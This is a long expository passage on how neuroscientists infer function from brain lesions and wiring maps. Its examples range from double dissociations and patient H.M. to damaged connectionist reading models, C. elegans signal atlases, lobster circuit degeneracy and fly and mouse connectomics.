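Neurologists were learning from brain damage long before anyone could record from a single neuron. If a patient loses part of the brain and can no longer do something, neurologists infer that the missing part was needed for it. It is harder to infer what that part does. Cutting a cash register's power cord stops it from adding, for example, but the cord only supplies power.

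### Single and double dissociations

A researcher can narrow the possibilities by looking at what the patient can still do. If damage impairs one task and spares another, the result is called a single dissociation. Cutting the power lead would stop the register's display and drawer as well as its adder, so a fault that affects only the adding must be in something the display and drawer don't depend on. But the impaired task may just be harder than the spared one. In 1930 the American psychologist Karl Lashley reported that damage to more than 15 per cent of a rat's cortex seriously impaired its ability to run a complex maze, wherever the damage was. Damage to as much as half of the cortex left a simpler maze habit intact. Because the location of the damage didn't matter, this dissociation doesn't show that rats have a region for complex mazes.

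In 1955, the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stricter test, which Davies (2010) explains in *Double Dissociation*. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it hard to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. That could simply be because the visual task is more easily disrupted. But if damage elsewhere impairs the touch task and spares the visual one, this explanation can't account for both results. Teuber called this pattern a double dissociation.

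*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) gives figures for a well-known example from reading. A patient known as K.T. could read all regular and made-up words, but only 47 per cent of irregular words, such as "pint". Another patient, W.B., could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have two routes for reading aloud, one for looking up whole words and one for applying rules that turn letters into sounds.

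The case for separate parts is stronger when each patient outscores the other on one task, as K.T. and W.B. apparently do. Suppose instead that one patient scores 80 on a first task and 60 on a second, while another scores 20 and 40. Each does better on a different task, but the first patient outscores the second on both. A single shared resource could explain this if a severe shortage of it impairs the first task more than the second.

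Even then, the inference relies on assumptions. Davies lists three: the mind has partly independent components, damage can remove components but cannot add any or reorganise the rest, and all healthy people have the same components. Gregory challenged the second with his example of the howling radio. Teuber thought a double dissociation could give conclusive proof, but Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically.

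### Patient H.M.

Neuroscientists have learned a great deal from brain lesions, most famously about memory. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a man with severe epilepsy. Afterwards the man, known as H.M., could form almost no lasting memories of new events, but he could still hold a short list of digits in mind and remembered much of his earlier life. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having done the task before.

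These results showed that people can learn a skill without remembering the practice, and that keeping an old memory does not require everything that forming a new one does. H.M.'s case alone did not show that short-term and long-term memory are separate stores. As Davies explains, his case also fits a model in which everything passes through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory, since damage to the later stage would spare the earlier one. But in 1969 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient, K.F., who could repeat only one or two spoken digits yet learned lists of words normally. If K.F.'s short-term store was badly damaged, words must have reached long-term memory some other way.

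Researchers reached these conclusions without a running model, and the conclusions improve our understanding of memory by several of the usual tests. A doctor can use them to predict what a patient with similar damage will forget, and to explain to the family why the patient may still learn to use a walking frame. But the operation removed several structures together, so it could not show which of them mattered. The conclusions also do not explain how the hippocampus helps to store an event, what changes in the brain when it does, or how a smell can bring the event back years later. Hebb's proposal about connections that grow stronger is the kind of idea that could explain these things, but it cannot be found in a list of lost and spared abilities.

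### Parts that can replace each other

Removing one part of the brain at a time misleads researchers when another part can take over. Suppose either of two parts can do a job alone. Removing only one changes nothing because the other still does the job. Single lesions would therefore lead a researcher to conclude that neither part is needed, even though removing both stops the job.

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician and economist, devised a way in 1953 to divide the credit for a joint result. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) compares the problem to sharing an energy bill among people in an office who use different amounts. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) applies Shapley's method to lesions by treating the parts of a system as players in a game. Here *v*(*S*) is how well the system performs when only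 the parts in the set *S* are intact. The Shapley value of part *i* is:

γᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

To use the formula, one starts with all *n* parts missing and puts them back one at a time. *S* is the set of parts already in place when *i* goes in, and the bracket is the improvement from adding *i*. The sum runs over all *n*! possible orders, and dividing by *n*! gives the average improvement.

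A and B can be added in two orders. Whichever part is added first raises performance from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each part's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, (1 + 0)/2, or one half. The two values add up to the performance of the whole system, as Shapley values always do when performance with nothing intact is zero.

Monkeys seem to have a circuit of roughly this kind. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, describes two areas that can trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Each connects directly to circuits in the brainstem that drive the eyes. Permanently destroying one area impairs the movements only temporarily, but destroying both impairs them permanently. In an idealised version of this circuit, the eyes move if the brainstem circuit and at least one of the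 two areas are intact. If all three parts are removed, they can be restored in six different orders. Restoring the brainstem circuit is the step that makes the eyes move again in four of these orders, and restoring each of the two areas is that step in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for the brainstem circuit and 1/6 for each area, whereas single lesions would give the two areas no credit.

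But a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not how. Suppose A and B are both essential, so neither can do anything alone. Whichever is added second now contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so each again gets one half. Two parts that back each other up therefore have the same values as two parts that only work together, and a researcher has to look at the separate lesion results to distinguish the two cases.

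The method also needs a lot of data. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025) applies it to 150 brain areas, which can be intact or damaged in about 10⁴⁵ combinations. No hospital will ever see more than a tiny fraction of these, so researchers must estimate the rest. They can make any lesion in a computer model, but they still cannot try every order. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* (2025) used a random sample of 1,000 orders for each part and found essentially the same values with 10,000.

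### Damage at a distance

A lesion can also stop intact parts from working. In 1966 James Sprague removed a large area at the back of the cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats no longer responded to anything in the opposite half of their visual field. When he then removed the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, the cats began to turn towards objects in the half of the field that had seemed blind. According to *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*, the recovery was partial, and cutting the bundle of fibres that joins the two colliculi also produced it.

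The second lesion showed that other parts of the cat's brain could, to some extent, let it notice things on the opposite side, but that something had been stopping them. The first lesion alone would have suggested that the cat needed that part of its cortex to do this. Sprague proposed that the colliculus on the healthy side was suppressing the one on the damaged side, which had lost its input from the cortex. *On the Application of Developmental Cognitive Neuroscience in Educational Environments* instead attributes the imbalance mainly to fibres from the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, which cross in the same bundle. Both accounts predict that cutting the bundle will help, so the results of the original two lesions don't show which is right.

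The effect of losing a brain area also depends on how long the animal has had to recover. Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues compared temporary and permanent losses of the same areas in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). They trained rats to press a lever twice with a precise pause between the presses. Injecting a drug that temporarily silenced the motor cortex severely disrupted the rats' performance, but rats that had recovered from the destruction of their motor cortex could still perform the sequence. The team found the same contrast in male zebra finches, which learn a courtship song. Silencing a small area called Nif badly degraded the song, while birds with permanent Nif lesions recovered it within days.

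The finch experiments also provided an explanation of how silencing Nif can disrupt a song that recovers after Nif is destroyed. Nif sends signals to HVC, an area that helps to control the song. Silencing Nif disturbed HVC's activity, which returned to normal after a permanent lesion as the song did. Suppose that a neuron in HVC fires when its input reaches 10, and that it gets a steady 4 from Nif and 7 from elsewhere at the right moments in the song. Without Nif, its input never reaches 10 and it stays silent. If it adjusts over the next few days so that an input of 6 is enough, it will fire at the right moments again. In this simplified case, silencing Nif abolished the song's timing even though Nif had supplied none of it.

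Neurocritic (2015), in *This Week in Neuroblunders*, objects that the permanent lesions were not harmless, because some of the birds' first songs afterwards were severely degraded. This fits the team's explanation, since HVC would need time to adjust. But recovery can have other causes. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that when an animal recovers from a lesion, either the area was never directly involved or another area has taken over its work. The rats' motor cortex certainly had a role, because Ölveczky's laboratory had found that rats without one could not learn the lever task in the first place. In the finches, comparing the two kinds of loss had only revealed a problem, and recordings from HVC then established the cause of the recovery.

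### Lesion network mapping

If damage in one place can disturb distant areas, patients with the same symptom may have lesions in different parts of a single network. Since 2015, researchers have used a method called lesion network mapping to look for such networks. They mark each patient's lesion on a map of a healthy brain. Then they use scans of about a thousand healthy people to find other regions whose activity rises and falls with activity at that site. Regions linked to most of the patients' lesions make up the proposed network for the symptom. More than 200 papers have used the method, and some clinical trials use its maps to choose where to stimulate patients' brains.

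In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argued that it tends to find the same network whatever the disorder. They showed that the whole procedure reduces to a short calculation:

network map = Σ (*M* × *C*)

*C* is a table of how strongly each pair of regions is linked in healthy people. *M* lists the regions each patient's lesions affect, so multiplying *C* by *M* selects the rows for those regions, and Σ adds them together. If the lesions are widely scattered, the total soon resembles the sum of all the rows, which shows only which regions have the most links overall. Similarly, someone who asked 25 people from across a village to name their friends would keep hearing about the same few popular villagers, whatever the reason for choosing those 25.

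Van den Heuvel and colleagues re-analysed 102 published maps. Up to 74 per cent of them included at least one of a few regions, such as the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. The researchers also took lesions that disrupt people's sense of controlling their own actions and moved them to random places 1,000 times. The resulting maps typically had a correlation of 0.84 with the original map.

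Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard, who use the method, replied that they already check whether a map is specific to a condition by comparing it with maps for other conditions. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that van den Heuvel does not think such tests can solve the problem, because every map still comes from the same table. František Váša of King's College London told Askham that the truth is somewhere between the two positions.

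A later study supports Váša's view. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each set of lesions around the brain at random 10,000 times, preserving their sizes, shapes and overlaps. They then kept only the regions that the real lesions implicated more often than the random ones did. The map for visual loss still included the visual cortex, the amnesia map included the hippocampus, and the stuttering map included the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. No regions remained for migraine, though that map was based on only 11 lesions. Van den Heuvel and colleagues had also tried a random-lesion test, and 70 of 78 maps failed it. Some of the networks therefore seem to be real, but a published map is good evidence of one only if it has passed such a test. Finding the hippocampus on the amnesia map also adds little to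 what Milner learned from H.M., because the map does not show what the hippocampus does.

### Damaging a network that reads

Researchers can damage a computational model and inspect its workings. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, and Tim Shallice used one in 1991 to study deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. People with deep dyslexia make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". Nearly all of them also confuse words that look alike, and they make mixed errors, such as "skirt" for "shirt". In two patients, mixed errors were more common than they would be if the two kinds of error coincided only by chance. Diagrams with boxes for spelling, meaning and sound did not explain why the same patients make both kinds. If each kind came from damage to a different box, some patients should make one kind without the other.

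Hinton and Shallice trained the network to turn the spellings of 40 short words into meanings, represented by 68 features such as "has legs" and "made of metal" (Plaut and Shallice, 1993, *Deep Dyslexia*). Signals passed from units for letters, through an intermediate layer, to units for the features. The feature units also exchanged signals with a group of "clean-up" units, which gradually turned a rough first guess into the exact meaning of a word. Researchers call such an end point an attractor. The network settles into it from a nearby first guess, as a ball rolls down the side of a basin to the bottom.

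After training, Hinton and Shallice removed units or connections from different places, or added random noise to the connections. They counted four kinds of error:

| Error | What the two words share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | A letter | "cat" read as "cot" |
| Semantic | A category of meaning | "cat" read as "dog" |
| Mixed | Both | "cat" read as "rat" |
| Other | Neither | "cat" read as "mug" |

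Damage almost anywhere in the network produced visual, semantic and mixed (both visual and semantic) errors more often than random responding would. For all but one type of lesion, mixed errors were also more common than would be expected if visual and semantic errors occurred independently. The choice of words did not itself favour mixed errors. Of all possible word pairs, 36 per cent shared a letter, 18 per cent shared a category and about 6 per cent shared both, close to the 6.5 per cent expected if spelling and meaning were unrelated (0.36 × 0.18).

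Attractors explain why damage to the part of a network that represents meanings can cause confusion between words that look alike. The network tends to respond similarly to similar spellings, so its first guesses for "cat" and "cot" lie close together, on either side of the line between two basins. The clean-up units then move each guess further into its own basin. Damage shifts the line, so the guess for "cat" may end up in the basin for "cot". Nobody had worked out this explanation from the patients' errors, and Plaut and Shallice warn that intuitions about how such networks behave when damaged are unreliable without simulations.

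The model is far from a full account of reading. Its makers chose the features by hand, and it could not produce speech. Researchers have also described three patients who make semantic errors but few visual ones. Their damage may lie between meaning and speech, in a stage the network lacked, but a theory is hard to refute if any patient who doesn't fit it can be explained by damage somewhere else.

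One of the network's results shows how a single patient could mislead researchers. After Hinton and Shallice cut the connections from the clean-up units to the features, the network still read 75 per cent of food words correctly, but at most 34 per cent of the words in any other category. A neuropsychologist who saw this pattern in a patient might well propose a separate store for food words. But when the researchers trained a second copy of the network from different random starting values and damaged it in the same way, the advantage for food words disappeared.

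### Dissociations without modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a similar network to challenge the standard inference. Two real patients had opposite difficulties. C.A.V. read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones, whereas P.W. read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. The traditional conclusion would be that the brain has separate parts for the two kinds of word.

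The network used the same units for all words, with no separate parts for abstract and concrete ones. But concrete words had more features of meaning, so the clean-up units could better correct a poor first guess for them. When Plaut damaged the connections from the letters, this impaired the network's reading of abstract words more, because they depended on a good first guess. When he damaged the connections to the clean-up units, this impaired its reading of concrete words more, because they depended on the clean-up. The double dissociation did reveal two parts with different jobs, but the jobs were making a first guess and correcting it, not reading abstract and concrete words.

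Bullinaria thinks this is mostly a dispute about what to call a module, since the two places Plaut damaged contribute differently to the two kinds of word. He also warns that some double dissociations in artificial networks arise only because the network is small, so that one unit can matter enough to a few words to act as a module by itself. When he and Nick Chater simulated networks with many more units, these apparent double dissociations became single ones, in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. Learning "tint" and "dint" strengthens the same connections, while "pint" requires different ones, so a damaged network loses "pint" first.

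Davies defends double dissociations by arguing that neuropsychologists never needed them to be proof. No set of data logically entails the theory that explains it, he argues, and nobody objects to reaction times on that ground. Like other scientists, neuropsychologists infer the best available explanation, and models such as Plaut's give them more explanations to compare. Chater is more sceptical. He thinks a double dissociation is not a reliable general guide to the structure of the mind, but he agrees that particular cases can be good evidence when researchers consider them along with everything else they know.

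Davies is right about the logic, but his defence makes the value of a dissociation depend on which rival explanations researchers have thought of and tested. Before anyone had damaged an artificial network, separate stores for abstract and concrete words looked like a much better explanation than they do now. Evidence from patients can also count against the models. When damaged, Bullinaria's networks with a single route from spelling to sound mispronounce irregular words as if they were regular, much as patients like K.T. do. But they do not lose the ability to read made-up words while keeping real ones, as W.B. did, so that case remains a problem for the view that one such route is enough.

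## How far a wiring map predicts what a circuit does

Damage studies often don't show how the surviving parts of a brain affect one another. A wiring map should help, because it shows the synaptic routes from one neuron to another. Researchers test how much it helps by comparing what they expect from the wiring with what they record from the neurons.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

Neuroscientists have had the longest to try predicting function from wiring in *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a map of the connections between its 302 neurons in 1986. Neuroscientists still have no agreed account of how these neurons produce the worm's behaviour. Emmons (2024), in *Functions of C. elegans Neurons from Synaptic Connectivity*, writes that the circuits behind it remain incompletely described and that the functions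 of many neurons are unknown. The original map had gaps. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), it lacked many connections in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, and people who tried to complete it assumed that a few traced neurons were typical of others. But Emmons used newer and much fuller maps of both sexes, so missing connections are unlikely to be the main problem.

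The worm's response to touch is one of its best understood behaviours. If something lightly touches its tail, the worm speeds up. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring map to pick out neurons that might be involved, then killed them with a laser to see which ones the response required. The touch-sensitive neurons in the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons. Only one of those classes was essential, and it receives just four of the synapses. For touches to the head, the essential link is two synapses out of 58. The map narrowed the list of candidates, but choosing the neurons with the most synapses would have picked the wrong ones, and the experimenters needed lesions to identify the right ones.

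Randi, Sharma and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to a pulse of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they aimed a pulse of half a second or less at a single neuron and recorded the activity of the other neurons in the head. Across 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded to stimulation of the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

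The results partly matched the wiring. A neuron was more likely to respond if it had a direct synapse from the stimulated one, and less likely the more steps there were between them. Yet in many pairs with a direct synapse, the team found that stimulating one neuron had no reliable effect on the other.

Because signals also travel by indirect routes, Randi and colleagues calculated how the whole network should respond. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and estimated from gene activity whether it excites or inhibits. Pairs of neurons with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But across all pairs *R*² was below zero, which means the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. The team then chose the connection strengths and signs (excitatory or inhibitory) that best fitted the measurements, without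 adding any connections missing from the map. The fit improved but was still poor.

Some of the missing signals do not pass through synapses. Neurons release chemicals, including small proteins called neuropeptides, that drift through the surrounding fluid to any neuron with a suitable receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts this kind of release. A smaller share of pairs responded, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. For example, stimulating a neuron called RID in normal worms strongly activated three types of neuron it has no direct connection to, but in the mutants these responses were weak or absent. The shortest wired routes from RID to those neurons depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. The team found 53 pairs that seem to communicate only through released chemicals, and their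 signals were about as fast as those between other pairs.

The map is only partly responsible for the poor fit. The calculation relied on assumptions about timing and about how neurons respond to their inputs, and some of these may be wrong. The worms were also unusual, because the team held them still during recording and even when free they crawled at about a seventh of the normal speed. Randi and colleagues reply that some pairs of neurons joined by a synapse show no response, while others respond strongly with almost no wiring between them, and that no calculation is needed to see this. Their reply is convincing for the worm, but chemicals that drift between neurons may matter less in a larger brain, where they have further to travel.

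Their atlas of signals predicted which neurons' activity rises and falls together in an unstimulated worm better than the wiring did. But the atlas is also a descriptive map, and it does not explain what the worm gains when RID activates other neurons. The experiment is therefore evidence that wiring is an incomplete description of the worm's nervous system, but not that description itself was the wrong approach.

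### What wiring maps leave out

A wiring map omits more than drifting neuropeptides. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recounts that the neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann asked in 2013 what, besides a map of synapses, people would need to model a circuit. Marder studies the nerves of the crab's stomach and Bargmann studies the worm, so both already had wiring diagrams and knew their limits.

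The missing facts include a synapse's sign (whether it excites or inhibits) and its strength. Researchers usually estimate the sign from the chemical a neuron releases, but this can mislead them because some neurons release chemicals with opposite effects. One neuron in the worm has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour with glutamate but excites it with neuropeptides. The touch experiments showed that the number of synapses is also only a rough guide to strength.

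Maps made with an electron microscope also tend to miss electrical synapses, tiny channels that let current flow directly from one cell into another. *Disentangling how the brain is wired* (2024) lists them among the signals that such maps of the fly do not capture. These synapses matter because they create extra routes through a circuit. In *Understanding Brains* (2015), Marder recalls that in the early 1980s she and Judith Eisen realised that nine circuits among three types of lobster neuron would all fit their recordings. They found the right one by killing individual neurons with light.

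Even a map that includes both kinds of synapse can be ambiguous. ADL, a sensory neuron in the worm, detects a chemical that other worms give off. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the source, whereas its electrical synapses encourage it to gather with the others. Which effect prevails depends on the worm's sex and circumstances, so the map alone cannot predict which way the worm will go.

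Circumstances often affect a circuit through neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons and synapses behave for seconds, minutes or hours. Around dawn, certain cells in the retina release dopamine, which closes electrical synapses in the night-vision pathway. In the crab's stomach circuit, neuromodulators can alter every neuron and every synapse, and some connections have no effect until the right neuromodulator is present.

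A connectome records a brain's connections at a single moment, but those connections change with experience. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that this capacity for change "is what makes a brain a brain".

Some of these omissions are only gaps in the data. The table that Sporns and colleagues proposed had room for several of them, and better methods may eventually fill it in. Neuromodulation is harder to include because the correct entry for a connection would depend on the time of day or whether the animal was hungry.

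### Two neurons with the same map

The sign of a connection can completely change what a circuit does, even if the circuit has only two neurons, A and B. A simple equation for their activity is:

dx/dt = −x + Wx

Here *x* is two numbers, the activities of A and B relative to their resting levels. The −*x* term returns each neuron to rest if nothing drives it. *W* is a table of how strongly each neuron drives the other. Suppose the map shows one connection in each direction, both of size 2.

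If A excites B and B inhibits A, the two connections have opposite signs:

dA/dt = −A − 2B

dB/dt = −B + 2A

If each excites the other, the signs are equal:

dA/dt = −A + 2B

dB/dt = −B + 2A

The circuit's behavior in each case depends on its eigenvalues, λ, which are the rates at which its basic patterns of activity grow or shrink. For two neurons of this kind, (λ + 1)² equals the product of the two connection strengths. If the connections have opposite signs, the product is −4, so λ = −1 ± 2*i*. The −1 means that activity shrinks to rest, and the imaginary part means that it oscillates as it shrinks. If they have the same sign, the product is 4, so λ is 1 or −3. The positive value means that one pattern of activity keeps growing.

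Suppose something nudges A to 1 while B is at 0. Two units of time later, the circuit with opposite signs has almost settled, with A at −0.09 and B at −0.10. In the circuit where the neurons excite each other, both have reached about 3.7 and are still rising. A third possibility is that each inhibits the other. This gives the same eigenvalues as mutual excitation, but now A rises to 3.7 while B falls to −3.7, so the circuit acts as a switch that lets one neuron win. (Real neurons would level off at some point.)

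A map without signs is the same in all three cases. Connection strength matters too. If the neurons excite each other with strength 0.5 instead of 2, the eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, and the activity dies away. Someone who knew the signs and strengths could work all of this out on paper, without running a model.

### Many settings for one rhythm

Knowing whether each connection excites or inhibits is not always enough to predict what a circuit does. In lobsters and crabs, a cluster of about 30 neurons controls the muscles of the stomach. Some of them produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in bursts, always in the same order. A pacemaker group fires first and silences the other two, which then recover at different speeds, so one bursts before the other. Then the cycle starts again. Researchers know the main connections and know that the chemical synapses among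 these neurons are all inhibitory.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal would have to set this circuit's properties. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to take over the receiving cell. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of the second neuron and six of the third, and the versions of each neuron differed in their membrane channels. This gave 135,000 combinations of synapses and 150 combinations of neurons, or 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating and sorting them took several months.

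About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The team then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, all 15 features fell within the normal range. These circuits had very little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from the second neuron to the third, was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals.

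Different circuits or settings can produce the same behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. This happens even when the behaviour has to match closely. Prinz and colleagues picked out 633 circuits whose rhythms matched one example to within 10 per cent on every feature, and most of the synapses in these circuits still varied in strength over the full range.

Circuits with identical synapses also produced quite different rhythms if their neurons differed. About 4.8 million of the simulated circuits had all seven connections. A map showing only which neurons connect would be the same for all of them, but most did not produce a normal rhythm. Prinz and colleagues often found no obvious reason in a circuit's settings for its behavior. These circuits had only three neurons and the researchers knew every setting, so this is evidence that understanding even a small circuit may require a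 running model.

Degeneracy also makes it risky to combine measurements from several animals. Suppose a circuit works only if the strengths of two synapses multiply to 100. It works in an animal with strengths of 2 and 50, and in one with strengths of 50 and 2. But averaging the two animals gives strengths of 26 and 26, which multiply to 676, so the circuit would not work. Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues ran into this problem in 2002 when they tried to build a model of a single neuron from averages.

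A simulation can show that very different settings would work, but not that real lobsters use them. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues challenged Prinz and colleagues' study on this point in *Models wagging the dog*, drawing on their own recordings and models. Experiments support Prinz and colleagues on the neurons, since the same identified neuron had several times as many of some channels in one animal as in another, but how much the synapses vary is a separate question. A later study from Marder's laboratory, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), altered the settings of 100 different models that produce similar rhythms. The rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own membranes. If real circuits behave like these models, a wiring map leaves out the properties to which the rhythm is most sensitive.

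### Predictions from wiring that held up

Researchers can still make good predictions from wiring. The comment article *Linking structure and function* (2025) even concludes that maps of the fly already show that function can be predicted from structure.

One of the best examples is the T4 and T5 cell types in the fly's visual system, which respond to movement in a particular direction. To detect movement, a circuit has to compare what happens at neighbouring points at slightly different times. Researchers traced a small piece of this system and found that different types of neuron contact T4 and T5 cells at different positions along their branches. According to *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (2025), this arrangement suggested several ways the cells might make the comparison, and researchers spent the next decade testing them. The map was so useful partly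 because physiologists had already studied how flies see movement for years and knew what sort of arrangement to look for.

In another case, the map led to an idea that no earlier recordings had suggested. A pair of very large neurons, the giant fibres, triggers a fly's escape. Researchers mapped the synapses onto the output fibres of 1,314 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and noticed that eight little-known neurons contact the giant fibres. They predicted that these eight would influence escape. Later experiments, described in the review *Connectomes* (2026), confirmed the prediction and established the direction of the influence, which the wiring had not shown. Activating the eight neurons with light made the giant fibres easier to excite.

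In *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024) traced the pathway from the fly's eyes to the part of its brain that tracks direction, and predicted what several types of neuron along it respond to. UC Santa Barbara, where some of the team work, reports that Jennifer Lai confirmed some of these predictions by recording from flies in a virtual-reality arena.

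Anatomy has also given good clues in the retina. *Population-level geometric filtering generates motion-coherence selectivity in the retina* (2026) describes a mouse cell type called TH2, whose inner and outer branches are arranged differently. Its synapses are equally dense throughout, so the researchers asked whether shape alone might give the inner and outer branches different functions. They recorded from both and found that the inner branches respond to light in a small area close by, while the outer ones respond to light hundreds of micrometres away. The clue was the cell's shape rather than the cells it connects to, but it came from the same kind of anatomical study.

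These successes mostly concern vision and escape, where researchers already know a good deal about what the circuit has to do. They are also cases that researchers chose to report. Judging how reliably wiring predicts function in general requires a study that tests predictions for many neurons and reports the failures as well as the successes.

### Similar wiring and different responses

Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University carried out such a test in the fly. In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (2025), they recorded from about 500 neurons while showing the flies flickering patterns of blue and ultraviolet light. They then compared the responses of 43 cell types with what other researchers had predicted, or would predict, from the connectome.

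Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, predicted from wiring alone that six cell types would respond to edges or lines at particular angles. Currier and Clandinin found that predictions of this kind were accurate. In the conference abstract *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics*, Currier (2025) reports that the connectome was also a good guide to which cells prefer movement in one direction and which prefer certain colours.

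Other predictions did badly, most strikingly those about the size of a cell's receptive field, the part of the scene to which it responds. In these flies, the size of a neuron poorly predicted the size of the area it responded to, although many models assume that a neuron with wide branches responds to a large area. That rule seemed natural for the two parts of a TH2 cell in the mouse retina, but it does not hold across a whole set of cell types in the fly.

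Currier and Clandinin also found that cell types with similar connections did not necessarily respond alike. Currier told The Transmitter that "similar connectivity does not allow you to predict similarities in function". The preprint of *Infrequent strong connections* also concluded that a cell's responses predict its wiring better than its wiring predicts its responses.

Part of the explanation may be that a few strong connections largely determine how a cell responds. Currier and Clandinin found that a cell's strongest inputs have a disproportionate influence on its responses, and that these inputs resemble one another more than expected by chance. Two cells could therefore share dozens of weak inputs and still behave differently because one strong input differs. This would also help explain the failure with receptive fields, since a neuron's furthest branches may add little to its response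 if they carry only weak inputs. Giving more weight to strong connections might improve predictions. But this cannot be relied on everywhere, because the essential connections in the worm's touch circuit were among the smallest.

Clandinin compares simulations based on a connectome to a pointillist painting, which shows a recognisable scene from a distance but dissolves into dots close up. He thinks they can sketch what an area does, but that some researchers have tried to read too much into single dots. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) includes a result that fits this view. A model with the fly's wiring and random values for the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses correctly separated cells that respond more to light from those that respond more to dark, but it was poor at predicting which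 cells detect the direction of movement.

A prediction for a whole cell type may also fail for individual cells. In *Imprecision in Vision*, Wernet and Silies (2026) point out that fly neurons of the same type vary in their synaptic partners and in how many synapses they share with them. They suspect that cells of one type commonly perform slightly different computations. If so, some of the mismatch between wiring and responses comes from comparing cells in one fly's connectome with recordings from other flies.

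### Wiring and activity from the same mouse

Researchers can avoid that problem by recording from neurons and then tracing the wiring of the same neurons. The MICrONS consortium did this in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. It recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and photographed the tissue. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) introduces the data, which are free to use.

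Some of the first findings come from wiring alone. In one part of the tissue, researchers traced more than 70,000 synapses among 1,188 excitatory and 164 inhibitory neurons and found that different types of inhibitory cell tend to connect with different types of excitatory cell. Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, who worked on the study, told The Transmitter that this must affect how activity spreads through the cortex. He is very likely right, but the wiring does not show what the effect is.

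Other findings depend on having both a wiring map and recordings of neural activity. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) tests the old idea of like-to-like connectivity, that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. Earlier studies had found evidence for it in particular places. The researchers found that it holds within and between layers of the cortex and between visual areas, including for connections that run back from later areas to earlier ones. They compared the neurons' responses using a predictive model that they had fitted to the recordings, so the result did not come from the map alone.

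This result and Currier and Clandinin's finding in the fly could both be true of the same brain, because the two studies tested different relationships. The mouse researchers asked whether neurons that respond alike tend to connect to each other, while Currier and Clandinin asked whether cells that connect to the same partners tend to respond alike.

A wiring rule can also be real but of little use for predicting what a particular neuron does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 out of 10,000 pairs of neurons respond alike, and that 2 per cent of those 1,000 connect, compared with 1 per cent of the other 9,000. Then 20 connected pairs respond alike and 90 do not. Pairs that respond alike are twice as likely to connect, but learning that two neurons connect raises the chance that they respond alike from 10 per cent to only 18 per cent.

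The rule also does not explain why the neurons respond alike. One might be driving the other, or both might receive the same input from elsewhere. Or, as Hebb proposed, the connection may have grown because the neurons were already firing together. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to watch the connections form, or alter one and measure the effect on the responses. They cannot do either in tissue they have already cut into slices.

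## Simulations built from brain maps

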